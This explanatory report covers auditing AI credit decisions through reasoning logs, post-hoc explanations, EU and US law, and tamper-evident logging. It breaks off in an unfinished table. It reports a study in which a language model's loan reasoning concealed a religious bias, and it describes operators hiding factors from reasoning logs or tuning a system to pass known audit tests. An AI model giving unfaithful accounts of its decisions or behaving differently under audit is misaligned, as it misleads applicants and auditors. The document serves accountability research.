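# Auditing Automated Decisions with Real-Time Reasoning Logs and After-the-Fact Explanations

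## The two kinds of evidence an auditor can ask for

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use software to decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place or a benefit. An auditor, usually an outsider, examines how such a system reaches its decisions and whether those decisions are sound. To find out why one case was decided as it was, the auditor can ask for any records the organisation made during the decision, or for an explanation that somebody produces later. The two can conflict, and either can be wrong about the real reason.

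A hypothetical lender uses a language model that reads application files and refuses 50,000 applicants a year. In March it refuses someone who earns €31,000, wants to borrow €12,000, has fourteen months of credit history and lives in a poor district. The applicant complains, and in September an auditor asks the lender why it refused. The lender is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the decision system and is under audit. The auditor can open the March file or have the lender generate reasons in September.

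The March file may hold two different kinds of evidence. An *event log* is an automatic record of a decision's inputs, versions, tool calls, outputs and times. For this refusal, it would show the application as the model received it, the model version, the query to the credit bureau and the reply, the word "refuse" and a timestamp. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a fuller schema with six groups of fields, covering the decision's context, its logic, its links to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and timing data with cryptographic protection. The lender can fill in most of these fields routinely, but the "logic" field is harder because it is unclear what a language model's logic was.

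A *reasoning log* is a record, made during the decision, of the rules the system applied or the reasoning text it produced. For the lender's model, that text is the *chain of thought*, which a language model writes as it works towards an answer. In March it might have read, "Repayments would take a large share of income, and the credit history is thin. Refuse." An *on-demand explanation* is an account of the decision that someone generates afterwards, on request. The lender's September letter might give a single reason, that the applicant's income was too low for the loan amount.

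*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a later summary cannot replace a record of the reasoning as it occurred. Timing matters somewhat, because an unaltered record from March cannot have been written with a September complaint in mind. But a record made at the time can still be wrong about what drove the decision.

### What happened, what caused it, and whether it was justified

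Audits tend to run these three questions together. A complete, unaltered event log largely settles what happened, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) shows this for credit systems in which a model looks things up and calls tools over several steps. A provider can log enough for the monitoring that EU law provides for and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision. The lender's event log would show that the model received a postcode, but it would look the same whether the model used the postcode or ignored it.

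To find out what caused a decision, the auditor has to change something and see whether the decision changes. A *counterfactual input* is the same case with one or more facts changed. Suppose the auditor swaps the applicant's postcode for one across town, changes nothing else, and the model approves. The auditor then restores the postcode and lengthens the credit history to five years, and the model approves again. Finally, the auditor restores the original history and raises the income to €45,000, and the model still refuses. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so a careful auditor would run each version many times. Postcode and credit history each affected this refusal, but income did not over the range tested. The auditor could not have established this by reading the March text or the September letter, though either might have suggested which facts to vary.

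A reasoning log shows that the model produced certain words before it refused, but it is only weak evidence that the model refused because of what those words describe.

Justification is a separate matter. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They use the example of an appellate judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, without trying to work out what the trial judge was actually thinking. In their view, people subject to automated decisions are owed a justification more than an explanation, and a reliable, justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. On this view, fourteen months of credit history may be a good ground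 for refusing €12,000, whatever happened inside the model.

Most of the evidence for that judgement is outside the March file. This evidence includes the lending policy, the choices made in building the model and the pattern of outcomes across applicants. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes earlier work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who divide an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what records each stage needs.

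Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that the court analogy has a limit, since an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They also allow that a society may want race, ethnicity or religion never to enter a decision, regardless of the consequences. Whether a factor entered a decision is a causal question. If the worry about the lender is that postcode stands in for ethnic origin, nobody can settle whether its decisions are justified without first finding out what effect postcode had on them.

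### Faithful, complete and plausible

An account of a decision is *faithful* if the factors it reports produced the decision, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. The distinction comes from research on language software, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many authors blurred the two. Sun (2026) still separates them in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and adds *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps its reader do something.

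An account of a decision is *complete* if it includes every factor that mattered. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue for separating completeness from faithfulness. A language model's computation is spread across a large network, and a summary of a few sentences necessarily omits some of it, so a missing factor does not prove that the stated factors are false.

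The lender's September letter, which cites income as the reason for the rejection, is plausible but unfaithful, because raising the income did not change the decision. A letter citing the short credit history instead would be plausible and faithful, since the history did matter, but incomplete, because it would omit the postcode. It would be hardly more useful than the September letter to an auditor investigating discrimination. A letter citing both the history and the postcode would be faithful and complete, but some readers would refuse to believe that a bank turned someone down over which side of town they live on.

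Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also reject having people rate how faithful explanations are, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If a panel of experienced loan officers approves the lender's letters, that shows only that the letters are plausible. Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on some assumption.

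Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be strictly faithful on every input, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and kinds of input. This approach suits the lender's case because its letters could be accurate for applicants with heavy debts and badly wrong for applicants from a few districts.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

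How much an auditor can learn from a log depends on what kind of system made the decision. A written rule set is the easy case. If the lender's software refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, and the log contains "43%, limit 40%, refuse", then the log entry records the comparison that produced the refusal.

*Brain API* (2026) tests something close to this. The system it describes chooses which software capability should serve a request, checks the candidates against written policy, and records the alternatives as well as the choice. The test re-derived the choice from that record alone, as the top-ranked candidate that passed policy, in 10 of 10 decisions. The record also contained enough information to answer all six of the test's audit questions. An ordinary log from a checker that admits or rejects one proposal at a time contained enough to answer two, because such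 a checker never receives the alternatives. Ten decisions is a small test, and an auditor who re-derives a choice without the policies or the original inputs can confirm that the choice follows from the record, but not that the recorded policy results are correct.

Auditors should be somewhat suspicious even of a rule set. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. A loan officer may override the rules, or one of the rules may read "refuse if the risk score is below 600", in which case the log is faithful but the auditor still needs to know how the score was produced.

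Often the decision came from a statistical classifier. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) write such a system as *y = f(x)*, where *x* is a list of numbers describing the applicant (age, income and so on), *f* is a function learned from past cases and *y* is a score or a decision. The operator can log *x*, *y* and the version of *f*, but *f* produces no reasoning text to log. (A classifier simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, belongs with the written rules.) Any reasons given for a complex classifier's decision are an on-demand explanation, even if the software prints them immediately after the decision.

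Bordt and colleagues go further and deny that a complicated classifier has a single true reason for a decision. In their example, a refused applicant wants to know whether the low income or the postcode was responsible, and they answer that there is no mathematically unique way to divide the responsibility. Changing our invented applicant's postcode reverses the refusal, but so does lengthening the credit history, and it is hard to see what fact could make one of them *the* reason. An auditor can still get a true answer about whether this applicant would have got the loan at another address, because the classifier gives a definite output for each counterfactual input.

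A reasoning language model is harder than either, because it supplies text that looks like the missing reasons. Sun sets out the difference between explaining after a decision and reasoning before it in terms of what each step depends on. Write *x* for the application file, *y* for the decision, *z* for a later explanation and *r* for the chain of thought, and read *p(a | b)* as the probability of *a* given *b*:

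- Deciding, then explaining: *y* comes from *p(y | x)*, and then *z* comes from *p(z | x, y)*.
- Reasoning, then deciding: *r* comes from *p(r | x)*, and then *y* comes from *p(y | x, r)*.

Unlike a later explanation, the chain of thought could have caused the decision, which is an advantage. But *x* still appears in the last term because the model has access to the whole file when it decides, so the postcode can affect the decision without passing through the reasoning text. The postcode can also bias the reasoning text without appearing in it.

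Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Its reasoning did not mention religion for either application. It described the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when refusing the loan, but described the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving it.

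A more mundane obstacle is that a lender who rents its model may never receive the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, though on the company's newer models even this is off by default. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can use to continue a conversation but cannot read. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* likewise describes reasoning that users see only in summarised form. A lender that runs a model on its own machines may be able to get the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's downloadable model, which does expose it. Because a lender's reasoning log may be a summary written by a second model, an auditor should check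 whether it is before quoting from it.

### Who supplies the evidence, and how far the auditor can reach

The lender described so far might be honest. An honest operator wants to know whether its letters are wrong, so the auditor can mostly trust its records and spend the time on testing. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and contrast it with an adversarial one. Their standard example of an adversarial context is a refused loan, where the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank would prefer there to be none. The invented lender could truthfully name the credit history and leave out the postcode. An operator that expects audits could also instruct its model never to mention addresses in its reasoning, which would make the March log as unhelpful as the September letter.

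What the auditor can do about it depends on access. For the lender the levels look roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit made-up applications and see whether the model approves or refuses them |
| Outputs with explanations | Also request reasons for each decision, and check them against how decisions change |
| Logs | Read what the lender stored about the real refusal in March |
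| Replay | Run the March decision again from its logged inputs, versions and random choices, then run it with a different postcode |
| Full model | Examine the model's internal workings, and retrain or alter it |

These do not always come in order; an auditor may get logs but no right to submit test cases. The standard vocabulary also divides access a little differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box (some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output), white-box (everything inside, with the ability to retrain) and "outside-the-box" (documentation, code, training data and deployment details). Logs fit best in the last category, but reasoning text has no settled place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier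 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box testers sometimes get it, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes it in the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Both concern safety testing of the most advanced models, where the evaluator has no past decision about a particular person to reconstruct, so replay matters much less there than it does to the lender's auditor.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Bordt and colleagues go further, concluding that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions directly, using tests of the examiner's own design. That seems right for finding out whether postcode matters to the lender's model. The explanations are still worth auditing,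 though, because the lender sends them to people who rely on them. An auditor should catch a letter that gives income as the reason for a decision that was based on postcode.

Querying also has weaknesses. If the lender has updated the model since the refusal in March, tests run in September may not bear on that decision. Replay avoids this problem, but only if the lender kept the old version. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows what the tests look like can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A lender that could recognise the auditor's made-up applications could approve them on their merits while still refusing real applicants by postcode, and an auditor who saw only outputs would be unlikely to notice.

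## Finding out what the law requires to be recorded and explained

The March file's usefulness to the auditor depends partly on what the law required the lender to keep. EU law treats keeping logs and explaining decisions as separate duties, owed by different parties to different people. Since July 2026, the two duties have also had different starting dates.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

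Most of the duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A lender that rents a finished credit-scoring product is a deployer, while one that builds its own decision system on top of a general-purpose language model is probably both.

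The logging duty starts with the provider. According to *Article 12*, a European Commission page that reproduces that part of the Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include explaining why a particular person was refused.

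The Act prescribes minimum log content only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act sets no minimum for credit scoring, as Ajay Mahale points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, and a European standard on logging was still in draft in 2026. A lender could record little about each application and still argue that it complied, provided the log was good enough for monitoring.

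Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and other law may require longer. The provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system in general, for ten years. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires. Data protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The six-month minimum is uncomfortably short for the invented lender. If it refused the applicant on 3 March and the auditor arrives in mid-September, the period has already ended. If one company runs the model and another runs the credit bureau, neither they nor the lender need hold the whole record.

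The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but nobody else has to agree.

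| AI Act provision | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Who can use it | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can log events | Authorities checking compliance | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 19 | Provider | Logs kept for at least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Logs kept for at least six months | Authorities checking compliance | 2 December 2027 |
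| Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the decision | The affected person, on request | 2 August 2026, on one reading |

None of these provisions gives an independent auditor any rights, so an auditor hired by the lender or a consumer group needs a contract, a court order or an authority's backing to see the March log.

How much the lender must say under Article 86 is open to argument. Mahale reads the text narrowly, as requiring the lender to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements, but not how the model produced its output. On that reading, the lender might only have to say "our model recommended refusal, a loan officer confirmed it, and the main grounds were income and credit history". *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must also cover the specific data used,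 how the system used them and how it reached the outcome, because otherwise people cannot tell whether anyone broke the law. BEUC also asks the EU to issue guidelines saying so. Its reading goes some way beyond the words of the Article, but if changing the postcode would have reversed the refusal, it is hard to see how the postcode was not a main element of the decision.

A deployer that rents its system may not know the main elements of a decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that the deployer could build its explanation from the information that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. But Article 13 has the same delayed start as the logging duty.

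### A right without a record, or perhaps neither

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. Its recitals give late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the provisions the new regulation lists as deferred.

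Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, while the Act does not require anyone to keep the record behind it. This correctly describes which articles moved, but it is less clear whether people can use the right yet.

Article 86, however, applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the provision that makes an Annex III system high-risk is Article 6, which is in Section 1 of Chapter III and was deferred to December 2027 with the rest. If no classification rule is in application, arguably no system is high-risk yet, and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A defender of Mahale's reading can answer that Annex III is already public, and that the legislators could have deferred Article 86 but did not. But the list alone does not settle which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 also lets a provider take a listed system out of that class if, for example,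 it performs only a narrow procedural task. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, an August briefing from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reported that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft, with a final version expected by the end of the year. A model that decides whether to refuse a loan could hardly use the exemption, so the argument that Article 86 already applies is stronger for the lender than for most.

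A second difficulty comes from the amended Article 111(2). It covers high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III rules start, and it applies the Act to the companies behind them only if they significantly change the design after that date. The provision makes an exception for the Act's outright prohibitions and none for Article 86. Taken literally, a lender whose model is running today owes no explanation under the Act unless it substantially redesigns the model after 2 December 2027. That would leave Article 86 with almost no effect until then, since every system now in use is by definition in service before the date. The European Union's own recital calls the provision a grace period for providers, which suggests that the legislators were not thinking about the deployer's duty to explain. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

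Before December 2027, the lender probably has no duty under the AI Act to keep logs, but it arguably has a duty to explain its decisions. An auditor who wants to report a breach before then should look for a firmer legal basis than Article 86.

### The explanation that data protection law already requires

The legal basis is usually the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whoever controls their data for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The rule may still apply when a human makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated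 decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading case on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information, including a score, that showed her credit standing was very good. The Viennese court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false, because the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford the €10.

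A court-appointed expert thought CK should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice ruled differently, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The national court could, however, accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The company also had to explain why the profile it used differed from the result it had sent her.

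The Court requires explanations to be what this report calls faithful, so the lender's September letter does not meet the requirement. A letter saying "with the same file and a different postcode, we would have approved you" comes close to what the Court suggested. The lender can produce it by testing the model on counterfactual inputs, without explaining how the model works internally. Sending the applicant pages of raw chain of thought would probably not be enough, for the same reason that a description of every step would not.

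The ruling helps CK less in checking whether the explanation is true. If a company says that answering fully would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally refused access whenever trade secrets were at stake. In practice, an official will often be the one who can compare the explanation with the system. The GDPR also does not list what must be logged, but a lender that has kept neither the March inputs nor the March model version will struggle to show which principles it "actually applied".

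Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and BEUC takes this to exclude every case in which the GDPR right to an explanation applies. Article 86 would then mainly cover decisions that a human really does make, with the model's output as one input. For consumer loans it would cover even fewer cases, because the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation when a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, whether or not a human was also involved. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the similarly worded GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation must contain, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees. The GDPR may also change, since amendments were still before the European Parliament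 when Kowalski wrote.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is older and, for lenders, more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The creditor must either give the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant how to request them. If the applicant asks within 60 days of the notice, the creditor must provide the reasons within 30 days of the request.

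Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones, so "You did not meet our internal standards" and "you failed to reach a qualifying score" are both insufficient. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. A creditor that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The creditor need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The notice therefore has to be faithful but need not be complete. If the invented lender operated in the United States and postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, a letter citing only income would omit a principal reason and fail to describe accurately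 the factors the lender considered.

Working out which reasons were principal is harder. The commentary allows several methods and describes two. A creditor can report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same person. Both also assume a scorecard that awards points for each factor, which a language model does not do when it reads a file.

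The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it said that using an algorithm too opaque to yield specific reasons does not excuse a creditor from giving them. It also warned that explanations generated after the decision only approximate the model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation. In the 2023 circular, it told creditors not to tick the nearest box on its sample form if that box did not reflect the real reason.

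An auditor should be careful about citing either circular. Circulars are policy statements with no binding force, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so the auditor should check the current status of each before including it in a report. The duty to give accurate, specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

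Regulation B also preserves evidence better than the AI Act does. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and any statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. An auditor arriving in September would find the application and credit report from March. The regulation does not mention model versions or chains of thought, so the auditor might still be unable to replay the decision.

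### Why courts distrust reasons supplied later

All these laws let the lender write its explanation after the refusal. Courts have argued for decades about how much weight a late explanation deserves, mostly in cases against public bodies. The resulting rules would bind a benefits office that used the lender's model. They do not bind a private bank, but they are a useful analogy for its auditor.

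In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was considering a plan to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let those shares take part in the reorganisation on the same terms as the others, citing court rulings on the duties of company managers. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. It would not uphold the order on other grounds offered by the SEC's lawyers, because the agency had not relied on them when it made the order. The case returned to the SEC, which reached the same result with new reasoning based on its own experience and its statute, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. The agency could change its reasons, provided that it made the decision again and adopted the new reasons as its own.

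In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to an agency's own later explanation. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to some people brought to the country as children, because it considered the programme unlawful. After a lower court found this explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a memo that left the 2017 decision in place and added policy reasons. The Court held that the department could either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision and meet the procedural requirements for one. The department had chosen the first option, so the Court did not consider reasons absent from the 2017 decision.

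Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, argued that people need to be able to respond to the reasons an agency actually gave, without those reasons changing, and that the rule gives some assurance that they are not just convenient positions for litigation. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule exists to stop lawyers inventing justifications in court and should not stop an agency's head from supplying them. For an auditor, the majority's argument is stronger, because an explanation from the lender's chief risk officer in September can be just as convenient as one from its lawyers.

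English courts are slightly more willing to accept explanations given after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council gave a homeless applicant written reasons for refusing to house his family, and its officer later swore to materially different ones in court. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision. It said that later evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not fundamentally alter them. Exceptionally, such evidence may also correct or add to the reasons, for instance where someone made a transcription error or accidentally left out words. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court added that judges should ask whether the new reasons are consistent with the old, whether they really were the decision-maker's reasons at the time, how long the delay was, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them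 afterwards to support the decision.

An auditor could use most of this. If the reason logged in March was "credit history is thin", the lender may reasonably explain in a September letter that the applicant had fourteen months of history and that its policy is to look for two years, so long as that policy existed in March. The lender may also reconsider the application in September and refuse it on new grounds, but it should date that decision September and should not present the new grounds as its reasons for the March decision.

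The analogy fails in one important way. The courts' rules can catch a lender that changes its explanation, but this lender gave the same wrong explanation in March and September. The September letter's point about income elaborates on something the March text also mentioned and contradicts nothing in the log, so a judge applying *Ermakov* might well admit it as clarification, even though the letter is unfaithful.

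## Deciding what to log and proving the log was not changed

An auditor can hold the lender to the reasons it recorded in March only if the record contains enough information to test them and nobody has changed it since. Missing information is hard to recover later. If the lender did not store the credit bureau's reply on 3 March, it may be unable to get the same reply in September, because the bureau's file on the applicant will probably have changed.

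### One refusal, field by field

For the invented lender, a record good enough to audit would look something like this:

| Field | What it holds for the March refusal | Question an auditor could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and step numbers | One number for the application and one for each step, in order | Which bureau reply went into which decision? |
| Input as the model saw it | The exact text that reached the model | Did the model have the postcode? |
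| Retrieved documents | The policy passages the system looked up, with the time | Which lending policy did the model read? |
| Model and prompt versions | Identifiers for the model, its standing instructions, the software and the hardware | Is the system running in September the one that refused? |
| Random choices | The key behind each random draw | With the same draws and another postcode, would the model have approved? |
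| Tool calls | The bureau query, the reply and the time | What did the bureau report in March? |
| Reasoning text | The chain of thought, or a note that it is a second model's summary | What did the model write before refusing? |
| Rule applied | The cut-off or policy rule that turned the model's output into a decision | Did the model refuse, or did a threshold set by the lender? |
| Output | "Refuse", and any score | Does the letter match what the system decided? |
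| Human action | Who reviewed the case, when, and what they changed | Did a person decide anything? |

Many of these fields appear in the specification at the end of *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. The specification lists twelve requirements for working out afterwards which step of a system caused a decision. Mahale derived them from what is mathematically necessary for replay. No company has yet tried to comply with the specification, so its remarks about cost are educated guesses.

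The input field is easy to get wrong. The lender may store the payslip the applicant uploaded, but the model may have received only text that other software extracted from it. If that software misread €31,000 as €13,000, or cut the last pages off a long file, the auditor would need the extracted text to find out.

For tool calls, Mahale wants the operator to keep a copy of the reply and also label each tool by whether calling it again is harmless. Looking up a policy document twice is harmless, but a second credit search might leave a mark on the applicant's credit file, so a replay of that call should use the stored reply and record that it did.

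A model's name does not determine its behaviour either. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. They got 80 different texts, identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). The texts differed because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed, and all 1,000 came out the same once the researchers used software that removed this effect. A lender that logs only "temperature zero, seed 42" has therefore not logged enough to repeat the March decision. It also needs to record the model's numerical precision, the software versions, the type of chip and whether the server's load could affect the output.

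With sampling switched on, a language model chooses each token by a weighted random draw. If the lender's software takes these draws in sequence from a single random number generator, an auditor may change the postcode and find that the model writes one extra sentence, which shifts every later draw. The auditor then can't tell whether the postcode or the new draws changed the result. Mahale's remedy is to compute each draw from only the case number, the step number and the repeat number. Engineers can build this in with no extra effort when they design the system, but they can't add it to decisions already made, so Mahale ranks it as the most important requirement to adopt early. A lender that rents its model may have no control over how the draws are computed.

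The specification also requires the final decision to come from a fixed, recorded rule that does not call a model. The hypothetical lender fails this requirement if its model writes "refuse". It could instead have the model produce a score, then use a recorded rule to refuse applications scoring below 600. An auditor could then check the last step exactly, but would know no more than before about why the model gave a score of 580.

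*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) has the fullest design for logging human actions. It records approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance in the same log as technical events, each with the person responsible, the reason given and the limits of the permission. In the paper's example, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank's investigators have to search configuration files, software logs and email threads to find out which model version and prompts were live and who approved them. The invented lender could easily end up in the same position. If someone added "consider the applicant's district" to the model's standing instructions in February, the March record should lead the auditor to that change and to whoever approved it.

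Their working software would still record too little for the applicant's case. For individual requests, it stores the response time, fingerprints of the input and output and, optionally, a short preview. From that log, an auditor could learn that the model answered a request on 3 March but could not read the application.

### Recording the options the system rejected

The record so far does not include alternatives. The lender might have offered €8,000 instead of €12,000, or passed the file to a loan officer, and an auditor may want to know whether the system evaluated either option.

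The test in *Brain API*, in which a decision record answered six audit questions and an ordinary admission log two, concerns records of this kind. Its author, Alexander Chernov, asked:

| Audit question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
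| Was an option available that complied with policy? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision from the record? | Yes | No |

The score deserves less weight because Chernov both designed the record and chose the questions, which favour a system that picks among alternatives. The paper prints one of the ten decision records. It identified the original request only by a number and contained nothing about the conditions at the time, yet it got full marks because none of the questions covered either. An auditor of the lender would ask about both. The test does support the narrower point that an operator who wants to show it had no better option must log the options while it has them.

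### What the draft standards would require

European law sets no minimum log content for credit decisions, but two technical standards might eventually supply some. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of international standard 24970 on AI logging, lists the usual parts of a log entry as a time, source, event code, content and severity level. Its most useful provisions for an auditor require the developer to justify in its documentation how it chose which events to log, the accuracy of its timestamps and any limits it set for privacy or storage. The developer must also specify what the system does when the log runs out of memory. An auditor who finds a field missing can start by asking for the developer's justification. According to the draft's introduction, however, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

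The European standards body CEN drafted its *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) to support Article 12 of the AI Act. Under the draft, "traceability" in that Article means that the logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system was working to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender could satisfy this by showing that the approved model was running on 3 March and was assessing loan applications, without showing why the model refused anybody.

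CEN's draft is stricter about retention when a foreseeable harm is irreversible. The provider must then keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. It is debatable whether a refused loan counts as irreversible, because the applicant can apply elsewhere but may still lose a house purchase over the refusal.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that month that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, also refers to a final draft of the international standard. According to Mahale, comments on the European draft closed on 20 August. A standards catalogue gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition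 of 24970, about six months before the logging duty starts. While the standards are still drafts, an auditor can borrow ideas from them but cannot fault the lender for departing from them.

### Making a later change visible

Suppose the lender logged everything in March. In September, it has to answer a complaint, and it has a letter on file that gave low income as the reason for its decision. Someone at the lender changes the applicant's income in the log from €31,000 to €25,000. The auditor needs a way to detect the change.

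The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. Storing the fingerprint beside the record gives little protection, though, because whoever edits the record can recompute and replace the fingerprint too.

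A *hash chain* makes editing the log more laborious because each record's fingerprint covers both its own contents and the fingerprint before it. A toy rule with two-digit numbers multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the new record and keeps the last two digits. Each record here is just an income in thousands of euros, and the starting fingerprint is zero. The applicant is record 2.

| Record | Income logged | Original fingerprint | After someone changes record 2 to 25 |
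|---|---|---|---|
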